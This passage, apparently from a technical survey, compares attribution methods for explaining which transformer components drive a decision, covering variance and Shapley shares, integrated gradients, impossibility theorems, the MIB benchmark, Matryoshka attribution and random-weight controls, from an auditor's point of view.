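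A negative share is still only a clue, because a share describes differences between prompts, and its sign can differ from the sign of the component's contribution. Suppose one component always adds 4 to the margin, while another subtracts 3 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest. The margin is then 1 or 3, with a variance of 1. The second component gets a positive share equal to all of that variance, although it lowers the margin on every prompt.

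For the same reason, a component that does the same thing on every input has a variance share of zero, even if it decides every case. Suppose a component always adds 3 in favour of yes, and the rest of the model contributes −1 on half of the prompts and −2 on the others. The margin is 2 or 1, so the model always answers yes, but without the component it would always answer no. The rest of the model still gets 100 percent of the variance. LMG and PMVD give the same result, because a constant can't explain variation.

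An auditor who relies only on variance shares could miss the source of a standing bias, such as a general tendency to approve requests. Achen's level importance fills this gap by measuring each component's average contribution. These contributions add up exactly to the average margin, which here is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and an auditor should report them beside the variance shares. Mean ablation and resampling would also miss the constant component, but zero ablation would find it. The auditor could also add prompts on which the component behaves differently, so that it has some variance to measure.

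Variance shares don't explain a single decision either, because one prompt has no variance. The covariance is an average over prompts:

cov(mⱼ, M) = average of (mⱼ − mean of mⱼ) × (M − mean of M)

The first bracket is the component's contribution on one prompt, relative to its average. Summed over all components, these amounts equal the difference between that prompt's margin and the average margin, so an auditor can use them for a single incident. The variance share weights them by how far the prompt's margin is from the average, so a few extreme prompts can dominate it.

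Covariance shares are easier to compute than exact LMG when there are thousands of components, because they need only the recorded contributions, while exact LMG requires a regression for every subset. Shabuz and Garthwaite could not compute exact LMG for 20 predictors with the software they used, though their simulations suggest that 500 random orders give a good approximation. The covariance shares of a layer's heads also add up to the share of the whole attention layer, as Pratt's axiom about sums would suggest, whereas merging heads can change the LMG shares of components outside the layer.

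They don't predict the effect of removing a component, however. If we hold a component's contribution at its average and leave the others as they were, the variance falls by:

2 × cov(mⱼ, M) − var(mⱼ)

For the suppressing head this is −2 − 1 = −3, so the variance rises from 1 to 4, although the head's share was only −1. If later components also respond to the change, the result will differ again. Grömping warns about this effect of interventions, and self-repair is an example.

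Sometimes an auditor cares about which answer the model chose, not the size of the margin. Il Idrissi and colleagues define "target Shapley effects" for questions of this kind, such as whether a river will flood. These effects divide the variance of a variable that is 1 when the output crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. An auditor could set the threshold at a margin of zero. In the example with the constant component, though, the model always answers yes, so this variable has no variance to divide.

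The question of exclusion arises again when components act through others. Suppose an early head E determines what a later head F writes, and only F contributes to the margin directly. E's covariance share is then zero. We could instead regress the margin on the activity of E, F and a third head G, whose activity always matches E's but affects no later component. If F's activity also matches theirs, LMG gives each head a third of the variance. It correctly credits E, but it also credits G, which has no effect on the margin.

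Grömping accepts LMG's spreading of credit because a statistician with only observed data couldn't separate E from G. An auditor with access to the network can change each head's output and see whether F changes, so for that auditor, ignorance of the causes is no longer a good reason to give E and G the same share.

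## Which desirable properties can hold together

An auditor wants contribution scores that add up to the output, distinguish support from opposition, and don't depend on arbitrary choices. No definition has all three properties, and some combinations of properties are provably impossible.

### The definitions side by side

The first table compares six definitions, each applied to a single decision. "Symmetric" refers to Shapley's symmetry axiom, and "unaffected by grouping" means that merging two components adds their scores and leaves all other scores unchanged.

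| Definition | Complete | Signed | Zero if no effect | Symmetric | Independent of order | Independent of reference | Unaffected by grouping | Cost for n components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector length | no | no | no | no | yes | assumes zero | no | 1 run |
| Projection onto the output | yes, with σ frozen | yes | direct effects only | no | yes | assumes zero | yes | 1 run |
| Attribution patching | no | yes | yes | no | no, depends on where one takes the gradient | no | yes | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
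| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | no | depends on the path | no | yes | often 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Ablation | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | about n runs |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, by averaging | no | no | 2ⁿ runs, or about n per sampled order |

Projection is complete only if the list includes every component that writes to the output. The last four rows assume that no component on the list feeds into another. The Shapley row is for interventional payoffs, because conditional payoffs, including LMG's, can credit a component that has no effect.

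No row has a "yes" for all three of completeness, symmetry and grouping, because the three can conflict. Suppose the margin rises by 3 only if three heads are all active. Completeness and symmetry give each head 1. If an auditor treats two of the heads as one component, the margin rises only if this component and the remaining head are both active, so completeness and symmetry give each of them 1.5. But if grouping made no difference, the component would score 2 and the remaining head 1. Shapley values keep symmetry and change with the grouping. Integrated gradients can give 2 and 1, which violates symmetry.

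An auditor might also want the scores to predict what happens when any set of components is active. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that scores for single features can't do this even for simple functions, such as a sum of two products that share some factors. In the paper's calculations, the smallest possible total error grew rapidly with the number of features.

In the small network, A alone raises the margin by 4, B alone by 2, and both together by 4. Whatever two numbers we assign to A and B, the errors for these three cases add up to at least 2. Adding the pair's Harsanyi dividend of −2 as a separate score removes the error. You, Qu and colleagues prove more generally that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m group scores to be attributed without error. However, the auditor has to find the right groups, and a model with many interactions may need too many groups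 for the auditor to read.

The second table gives each definition's scores for the three components, with zero as the reference. The actual margin is 3.

| Definition | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector length | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Projection onto the output | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1, or 3 with S |
| Credit passed back through S | 2.67 | 1.33 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient at the actual run | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
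| Gradient at the reference | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | −1 | 3 |
| Ablation | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Restoring one component | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Every definition except vector length gives C the same score, because C changes the margin directly and in proportion to its output. These definitions disagree only about A and B, which interact through the cap. When several definitions agree on a real component, its effect is probably close to direct and proportional, like C's.

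### Adding up and staying constant

Completeness also conflicts with a property called weak dependence. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their inputs fall into regions and the output follows a single linear formula within each one. Weak dependence is the seemingly reasonable requirement that scores depend only on that formula, and so stay the same throughout a region, as the gradient does. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), who named the property in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that scores for a network's inputs can't generally satisfy both it and completeness.

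Scores that add up to the output can't stay constant within a linear region, because the output changes there. Srinivas and Fleuret use a looser definition of completeness, which requires only that one can recover the output from the scores and the input. Constant scores can't meet this definition either, because a linear formula with D inputs has D weights and a constant, and D scores can't represent all D + 1 numbers.

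In their example, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients, with a reference of zero, gives these scores for three inputs in the upper region:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points, but the scores rank x₂ first at one of them and x₁ first at another. The path from zero starts in the lower region, where x₂ matters more, and that region makes up a larger share of the path when the input is closer to zero.

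Srinivas and Fleuret solve the problem by also giving scores to the constants inside the network. In the small network, A and B each score 0, C scores −1, and the constant that sets the height of the cap scores 4. The scores add up to 3 and don't change under small changes to A and B. An auditor would learn that S is at its cap, but not which component brought it there.

### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

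Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear scores may be no better than guessing at predicting how a model behaves when its input changes. The result covers integrated gradients and the usual interventional form of Shapley values.

By "complete", they mean that the scores add up to the output minus its average over a set of reference inputs. Their "linear" is about models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. In such a model, each feature must get the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. For these models, the two properties leave only one possible score:

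score of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference inputs

This formula includes the function's value at the actual input and its average over the reference inputs, but not its slope at the actual input or anything else about its behavior nearby.

To see the consequence, take a single feature with an actual value of 1 and a reference of 0, and compare two models:

P(x) = x

Q(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

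Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature to 1.2 raises P's output to 1.2 and lowers Q's to 0.8.

Suppose an auditor sees the score and concludes, with probability p, that raising the feature would raise the output. Since the score is the same for both models, p is too. The auditor is right about P with probability p and right about Q with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities add up to 1, just as they would for someone who never saw the score. Bilodeau and colleagues state this in terms of statistical tests: a test's worst-case accuracy when the model has a certain behaviour, plus its worst-case accuracy when the model doesn't, is at most 1.

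The argument requires a rich enough class of possible models. For each local behaviour in question, the class must contain a model with that behaviour whose output elsewhere can vary enough to make the scores match. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Q needs only two neurons of the common ReLU type, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

Q(x) = 3 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

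The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. If the auditor knew that the model was a straight line, Q would be impossible and the score would reveal the slope. The theorem also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which aren't linear in this sense because they can credit one feature for another's function. Nor does it cover gradients, which aren't complete but give the right direction for a small enough change. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, it shows that the scores can mislead as badly as guessing, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

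### Optimising for the task or restricting the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing it directly. Once the task is clear, running the model on changed inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods. In the example, one extra run at 1.2 is enough to tell P from Q.

Another option is to train the scores for the task. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, their method for learning which components to keep. It learns an order, which doesn't change if a constant is added to every score, so the scores don't need to add up to a particular total. They give more weight to the fact that it directly optimises a task the user chooses, as Bilodeau and colleagues had advised. This is a good reply, but avoiding the theorem's assumptions doesn't show that a method works. The order also depends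 on the task, so one trained to preserve an answer while the other components are replaced may not show which component would change that answer if altered slightly.

One can also restrict the class of models. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models that fit what we already know, including the prediction. They call an explanation informative if the models it doesn't rule out form a less complex class. They measure complexity by how well the models in a class can fit random noise.

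By this standard, a gradient isn't informative about differentiable functions in general, because adding a tiny wiggle at the point in question can give almost any such function the required slope. It becomes informative if the function's slopes and curvature are small. For example, if the slope is 2 and can't change by more than 1 per unit of input, then raising the input by 0.5 must raise the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. Similarly, Shapley values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general.

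It is hard to give such guarantees for a transformer. Saturated attention weights, for example, have almost no slope but can change greatly on a different prompt. Günther and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead attest that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input, which assumes less about the model. Without either assurance, they consider current explanations of single predictions meaningless for auditing and doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

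### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Even if an auditor needs only a ranking, correlated features cause a different problem. In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- faithful: if a model's scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking
- stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained version of the model
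- decisive: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other.

The last property, which they call "complete", is unrelated to whether scores add up to the output. They also misstate Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Integrated gradients has both properties, and the theorem is about how little such scores can reveal.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some version of the model scores the first higher and another version scores the second higher. A decisive ranking must put one above the other, say the first. If the ranking is also stable, it must put the first higher for every version, so it isn't faithful to the version that scores the second higher.

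The conclusion therefore depends mostly on this assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If two features play the same role in the data, exchanging their roles inside any model that favours the first produces an equally accurate model that favours the second.

Among 50 tree-based models trained on measurements of breast tumours, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2 percent, so correlation alone is not enough to make a ranking unstable. On a dataset of real loans, correlated features never swapped places.

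The instability also appears in neural networks. When Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the tumour data, 380 of 435 pairs of features were unstable, meaning they swapped places in more than 10 percent of comparisons. Repeating the Shapley estimate on a single network made only 47 pairs unstable, so most of the variation came from retraining. *Signal or noise?* reports a similar problem in networks that classify electrocardiograms. Attribution maps from networks that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.52.

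This can affect the explanations people receive. In Caraker and colleagues' simulation of loan decisions, 43 percent of rejected applicants would have got a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 similar models the lender used.

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and report a tie when features are indistinguishable, which gives up decisiveness. With simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced swaps to below 1 percent, but the two measures of tumour size still swapped in 30 percent of comparisons. That rate fell to zero when they averaged all 50 models, apparently because this left no second average to compare with. An average also describes what this kind of model tends to learn, whereas an auditor investigating an incident needs to know what the deployed model did.

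### From input features to internal components

Both theorems are about a model's input features. We can apply Bilodeau and colleagues' result to components that don't feed one another, such as the heads in one layer, by treating their outputs as the inputs to the rest of the network, which computes the margin. The definitions of complete and linear then apply unchanged, and the later layers can usually represent a rich class of functions.

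The small network has a counterpart that shows the same ambiguity:

original margin = 4 × min(1, A + B) − C

counterpart's margin = 2.67 × (A + B) − C

With the actual outputs, both networks have a margin of 3, and integrated gradients gives 2.67, 1.33 and −1 in both. But halving A's output lowers only the counterpart's margin. Shapley values are also the same (3, 1 and −1) for the original and a network that computes 3A + 2B − C, but removing B lowers the second network's margin by 1 and leaves the original's unchanged.

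So this part of the theorem carries over, and a person who has only a table of such scores can't work out what would happen if a component changed. But the theorem doesn't limit what an auditor with access to the model can discover, because that auditor can change the component and rerun the network. It also doesn't apply to projections with the divisor frozen, since the margin is then a linear function of what the components write. If a component's projection is 2, halving its output lowers the margin by exactly 1 if everything else stays fixed.

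Less of the theorem about rankings applies here, because its proof needs two models that disagree and an auditor of a deployed system has only one. A ranking of that model's components can be both faithful and decisive if no two scores are equal.

If the auditor wants the ranking to hold for retrained versions as well, components have to be matched across versions by what they do. "Income" means the same thing in every version of a loan model, but "head 3 in layer 9" doesn't. Swapping the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves the network's function unchanged, but if the heads have different scores, it also swaps their places in the ranking, whether or not their outputs are correlated. This satisfies the theorem's assumption, but it shows only that a head's index has no meaning across versions.

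Even then, the mechanism can differ. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models that had the same architecture and differed from one another only in their random seed. All six were at least 98.9 percent accurate at naming the person receiving an object. The researchers used activation patching to find the smallest set of heads whose replacement usually made the model give the contrasting prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others two. When they required a 95 percent success rate, the five models needed two or three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed about the same. An auditor's findings about one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if the two perform equally well.

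The logic of the ranking theorem also applies to a single model if we replace retrained versions with different ways of analysing it. Suppose one auditor uses zero as the reference for both A and B, and another uses 0.75 for A and zero for B. With integrated gradients, the first auditor ranks A above B, but the second ranks B above A, with scores of 0.67 for B and 0.33 for A. If both choices of reference are defensible, no decisive ranking can agree with both sets of scores.

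Researchers have found this kind of variation in real models. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) searched for the circuit behind one task in one model, using different combinations of search objectives, ablation methods and other choices from published work. The resulting circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so they varied between analyses but still contained information about the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can also change a circuit substantially.

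Some disagreement between analyses may be unavoidable because a model's behaviour can have several correct explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible sets of connections that different sets can produce nearly the same final vector. These sets lead to the same prediction if the model's preferred answer scores far enough above the alternatives.

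An auditor can establish that some small set of components in a fixed model is enough, even if other sets would also be enough. He et al. tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220, with a limit on the probability of a false confirmation. The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold in the claim. If the threshold is 90 percent, confirming the claim takes roughly a hundred times as many interventions when the best set succeeds 91 percent of the time as when it always succeeds.

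## Testing whether the scores find the components that matter

Nobody knows the true contribution of each component in a real transformer, so researchers usually test how well attribution scores rank the components. They keep the components with the highest scores, replace the rest with reference values, and measure how much of the logit margin remains. Repeating this while keeping more components each time gives a curve, which should rise early if the ranking puts the most important components first.

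The height of the curve is the set's faithfulness, here measured relative to the margin with nothing kept:

faithfulness = (margin with only the set kept − margin with nothing kept) / (full margin − margin with nothing kept)

A faithfulness of 1 matches the full margin, and a higher value means that, on balance, the discarded components opposed the answer.

The table compares three rankings for the three-component network, with zero as the reference. The horizontal axis for the areas is the share of components kept.

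| Ranking | Scores that produce it | Margin with 0, 1, 2 and 3 components kept | Area under the curve | Area between the curve and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Shapley values, integrated gradients, signed ablation effects | 0, 4, 4, 3 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| A, C, B | ablation effects by size, ignoring the sign | 0, 4, 3, 3 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| C, A, B | vector length | 0, −1, 3, 3 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

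The area under the curve is largest when C, which opposes the answer, comes last. The gap between the curve and 1 is smallest when C comes second, because A and C together reproduce the full margin exactly. Neither test distinguishes Shapley values from integrated gradients or ablation here, although the three methods give B scores of 1, 1.33 and 0. The tests also don't check whether the scores add up to the margin.

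### A shared benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this procedure into a standard test. Its four tasks are naming the person who receives an object, adding and subtracting small numbers, picking the right letter in a multiple-choice question whose answer is in the prompt, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark uses only combinations of task and model in which the model gets at least 75 percent of the answers right.

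Every prompt has a fixed contrasting prompt, which supplies the reference values. The kept sets range from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. Researchers can rank either connections or whole components, but keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections. The public leaderboard scores entries on hidden prompts to make it harder to tune a method to the test.

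Mueller and colleagues use both areas from the table above. The area under the curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. It suits an auditor who wants to find the components that promoted an answer. The area between the curve and 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best. It suits an auditor who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour, including the effects of any components that worked against the answer.

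In the first round of results, the best method on average ranked connections by attribution patching with integrated gradients. Information Flow Routes, which scores closeness to the sum and ignores the chosen output, usually did modestly better than a random ranking. But on the task of naming the person who receives an object, its CMD was worse than random for both Gemma (0.75 against 0.69) and Llama (0.83 against 0.74).

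Exact activation patching of each connection didn't always score best either. On the same task, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen, where the method based on integrated gradients reached 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is slow. It also tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when thousands are replaced together.

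A competition on the benchmark later in 2025 produced no clear winner. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR results. The best CMD results came from an entry that discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. The two metrics can still rank that entry very differently. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, it beat the method based on integrated gradients on CPR (1.22 against 1.05) but did worse on CMD, where lower is better (0.45 against 0.14).

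The two metrics can describe different circuits, even for the same method. For GPT-2 small on the name task, the method based on integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. A circuit selection with an average faithfulness of 1.85 has an average distance from 1 of at least 0.85, so the CMD of 0.03 must come from a different selection of connections.

### Learning the ranking directly

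Matryoshka attribution, the method from Arora and colleagues, trains a ranking for this kind of test. Each component starts with a score of 0. At every training step, the method draws a pair of prompts and a random budget k, the number of components to keep. It then gives each component a mask between 0 and 1:

mask = sigmoid(score + c), with c chosen so that all the masks add up to k

output used = mask × the component's current output + (1 − mask) × its output on the contrasting prompt

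The rest of the model runs on these blended outputs, and the gradient of the margin adjusts the scores. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. A higher-scoring component always has a larger mask, so the smaller sets fit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name.

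Earlier mask-learning methods penalize every component kept, and each training run targets roughly one set size. Covering the benchmark's range of sizes with these methods takes about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution.

With ordinary gradient descent, the method's first step is, on average, proportional to integrated gradients with the middle of the path weighted most heavily, minus the average over all components. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because they measure slopes while the current ranking determines which other components are mostly intact. The method may therefore detect a component whose effect depends on what else is present.

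In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led the benchmark's leaderboard for ranking connections with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also ranked whole heads and MLP layers, and the next table gives averages over 12 combinations of task and model on the benchmark's validation prompts. Their own metric, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the kept set still favors the original answer, averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small sets count for more.

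| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, restoring one component | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Activation patching, removing one component | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Earlier mask learning (best single run) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

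Ranking components by restoring them one at a time did about as well as ranking them at random, which scores roughly 0.25 on CPR. Removing them one at a time did far better. Many components may have little effect unless others are restored with them. If so, restoring each one alone would give almost all of them a score near zero.

Integrated gradients did worse with 5 steps than with 10. With 5, its average CPR was 0.82, and on the name task in Qwen its CPR fell from 1.37 to 0.25. AttnLRP did better than RelP, which freezes the attention weights. But freezing them had worked better on short film reviews, so the two tests don't show which rule is better in general.

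The methods mostly agree about attention heads, but the weaker gradient methods differ from Matryoshka attribution on MLP layers, where attribution patching had also failed to match activation patching in GPT-2 Large. AttnLRP, the mask methods and single-component removal all produce rankings closer to Matryoshka's. An auditor who can check only some gradient scores should therefore start with those for the MLP layers.

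### What a score of 5.6 means

If the kept connections matched the whole model's margin at every set size, the CPR would be about 1. A score of 5.6 means that they recover, on average, 5.6 times that margin, because the ranking leaves out connections that oppose the answer. The kept connections therefore strongly support the answer, but they don't necessarily give an accurate account of how the model reached it.

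Arora and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in the metric. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some set sizes can offset failures at others. The horizontal axis is also linear, so large sets dominate. Sets with up to 1 percent of the connections, the ones a person might be able to read, account for only 1 percent of the axis.

The linear axis also explains the score for a random ranking. Faithfulness stays near 0 until half the network is included and reaches 1 when all of it is. The area under this last part of the curve is a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 1, which adds 0.25 to the score. Any ranking gets roughly that much because it ends with the whole network included.

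For rankings of connections on the validation prompts, the leaderboard's winner, Matryoshka attribution, had a CPR of 6.59, against 1.56 for the method based on integrated gradients. Its compactness was lower, however, at 0.83 against 0.93. Drawing small budgets more often during training raised its compactness above 0.9 but lowered its CPR.

Changing the method's training objective has a similar effect. On ten tasks, training on the margin gave an average CPR of 1.67. Training to match the original model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, gave 0.98, close to the 1 that a perfect match would give. Compactness was 0.52 in both cases. Most of the advantage in CPR on these tasks therefore comes from training on the quantity that CPR measures. Matryoshka attribution is clearly the best of these methods at finding sets that strengthen an answer, but the evidence that it finds better small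 sets is much weaker.

### How well simple size does

A test is more convincing if it includes baselines that take little compute. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with several such baselines on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including rankings by size alone.

Like UNPACK, layer-wise target propagation works backwards from the chosen token's output direction, holding the activations from the actual run fixed. At each depth, it computes a new direction and scores a component by projecting the component's output onto that direction. It assigns half of an attention head's credit to the content the head copied and a quarter each to the head's query and key. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, and no contrasting prompt.

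Jantsch and colleagues ranked heads and individual neurons, set all but the top-ranked ones to zero, and measured the probability of the right token. The table gives the average recovery as a percentage of the original probability.

| Ranking | Facts | Naming the person receiving an object |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.6 | 27.5 |
| Neurons by activation strength | 27.6 | 27.5 |
| Gradient alone | 27.6 | 31.0 |
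| Norm | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads by activation size | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |

Ranking heads by the size of their activation beat attribution patching on both tasks and beat the new method on one. This doesn't show that size measures contribution, because ranking neurons by activation strength recovered no more than a random order did. Much of the result could be explained by the number of heads alone. The model has 1,024 heads and more than 450,000 neurons, so a ranking that favours heads can keep every component that moves information between positions while keeping very few components overall.

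The recovery of 123.5 percent raises the same problem as a CPR above 1. On the name task, the probability of the right token rose above 140 percent of its original value with a small set of components, then fell as opposing components were added back. Jantsch and colleagues explain that their method scores only the chosen token's logit, so it misses components that help an answer by lowering the logits of competing tokens.

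They also ran the opposite test, setting the highest-ranked components to zero. Random rankings left about a fifth of the original probability, and every other method, good or bad, left less than 1 percent. Zeroing a network's largest components breaks the network whatever those components do, so this version of the test barely distinguishes one method from another.

How to split credit between content and attention is a choice, as it was in UNPACK. In a sensitivity test, component scores worked best when about 80 percent of the credit went to queries, keys and the gates that control neurons, while input-word scores worked best when 30 to 50 percent did. Jantsch and colleagues used an even split throughout.

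### Networks with known answers

Researchers can also build a network whose circuit they know. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to solve the name task with a prescribed circuit, then measured the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Random rankings should score about 0.5, though theirs happened to average 0.44.

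| Method | Score on the known circuit | CMD for GPT-2 small on the name task |
|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients along the input path | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients on internal activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The methods rank very differently in the two columns. Exact patching was the best of these methods on GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Information Flow Routes did poorly on GPT-2 small but equalled a version of integrated gradients on the known circuit. A single artificial model is weak evidence about large ones, because training doesn't usually produce such tidy circuits. But it does show that a method can reproduce a margin well without finding the intended mechanism.

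Published analyses of real models offer a less certain answer key. Earlier interventions had identified neurons in layer 18 of Llama that help compute answers to addition and calendar questions. Arora and colleagues checked how many of these neurons each method ranked highly. With suitable training settings, Matryoshka attribution equalled or beat integrated gradients, but with the standard setting of one optimiser parameter it did no better than chance. The earlier mask methods also did no better than chance, but one of them had an average CPR of about 3.5 on these four tasks, compared with 1.1 for integrated gradients. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a method has found the known neurons.

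In GPT-2 small, Matryoshka attribution, AttnLRP and the mask methods gave high scores to head 6 in layer 9, which is known to copy the right name to the output, but integrated gradients and single interventions ranked it among the lowest. Other copying heads can compensate when it is removed, which may be why single interventions ranked it low. All the methods gave a low rank to one of the published backup heads, so either they all miss its contribution or the published circuit is wrong about that head.

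### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

All these tests assume there is something to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to come out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because its methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights.

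The paper's simplest demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Although the model was untrained, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity predicted whether the reviews were positive more accurately than chance. The classifier can do this because random processing still preserves some information about which words a text contains. Its success shows that this information is available, but doesn't show that the network computes a judgement.

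In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights and found that maps of the pixels behind its decisions could still look plausible. Later researchers found apparently meaningful learned features in transformers with random weights. Causal methods can also match a random network to an explanation.

Faithfulness can mislead in this way because it is a ratio. Suppose an untrained network has a margin of 0.03 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. A set of components that recovers 0.027 is 90 percent faithful, even though the network can't do the task and the difference is noise. MIB's accuracy requirement excludes this case. An auditor who studies an unusual behaviour without such a requirement should check that the full margin is large enough to need explaining.

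The random rankings in MIB test whether a method beats chance at choosing parts of a trained network. To test whether the method would also have found something in an untrained network, researchers rerun the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. The trained network's result should stand out from a group of such runs. The probability that it beats all of 20 random networks by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5 percent.

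*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends narrower controls, such as randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained version of the model. Several of these need at most one forward pass. A partly trained model is often a stricter control because it can show whether a mechanism appeared along with the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Such controls matter most for more flexible methods. MIB has a separate test of whether a set of features represents a particular concept. For example, researchers take the features thought to represent the carried one in "17 + 25" and replace their values with those from "30 + 47", where nothing is carried. If they have found the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In the 2025 competition, a nonlinear method for finding features raised the success rate on this test from 75 to 83 percent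 for the concept of a city's continent in Llama. But Arad and colleagues warn that such methods are flexible enough to learn a concept themselves, so they can find concepts the model doesn't use.

### When several circuits pass the test

Random controls can't help when two explanations of a trained network are both good. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence allows only one value for it. The dead salmons paper argues that the most common questions in interpretability have no unique answer in this sense. It cites an exhaustive study of toy models, in which Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that fitted the same behaviour. Many remained even when they kept only faithful and minimal circuits.

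The small network has this problem. The smallest set that makes the margin positive could be A alone, with a margin of 4, or B alone, with a margin of 2. Comparing these margins with the full margin of 3 doesn't distinguish A from B, because both differ from it by 1. Removing each one from the intact network does distinguish them, because only removing A lowers the margin.

More tests can therefore narrow the list of explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one, because if A and B had the same output, they would be equally simple explanations and no test of their effects could favour either. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, but an auditor can repeat the search from different starting points and report how much the results overlap, as Oskin did.

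### Whether the tests favour their own definition

The benchmark defines importance by how much of the model's behavior survives when everything else is replaced with its outputs on contrasting inputs. This gives an advantage to methods that use the same definition to compute their scores. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution patching did better with contrasting inputs than with means or optimal constants, and they expected this because the test uses contrasting inputs. For GPT-2 small on the name task, the CMD (lower is better) was 0.03 with contrasting inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. On the model with the known circuit, where the test does not depend on contrasting inputs, using them gave a slightly worse score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants (higher is better).

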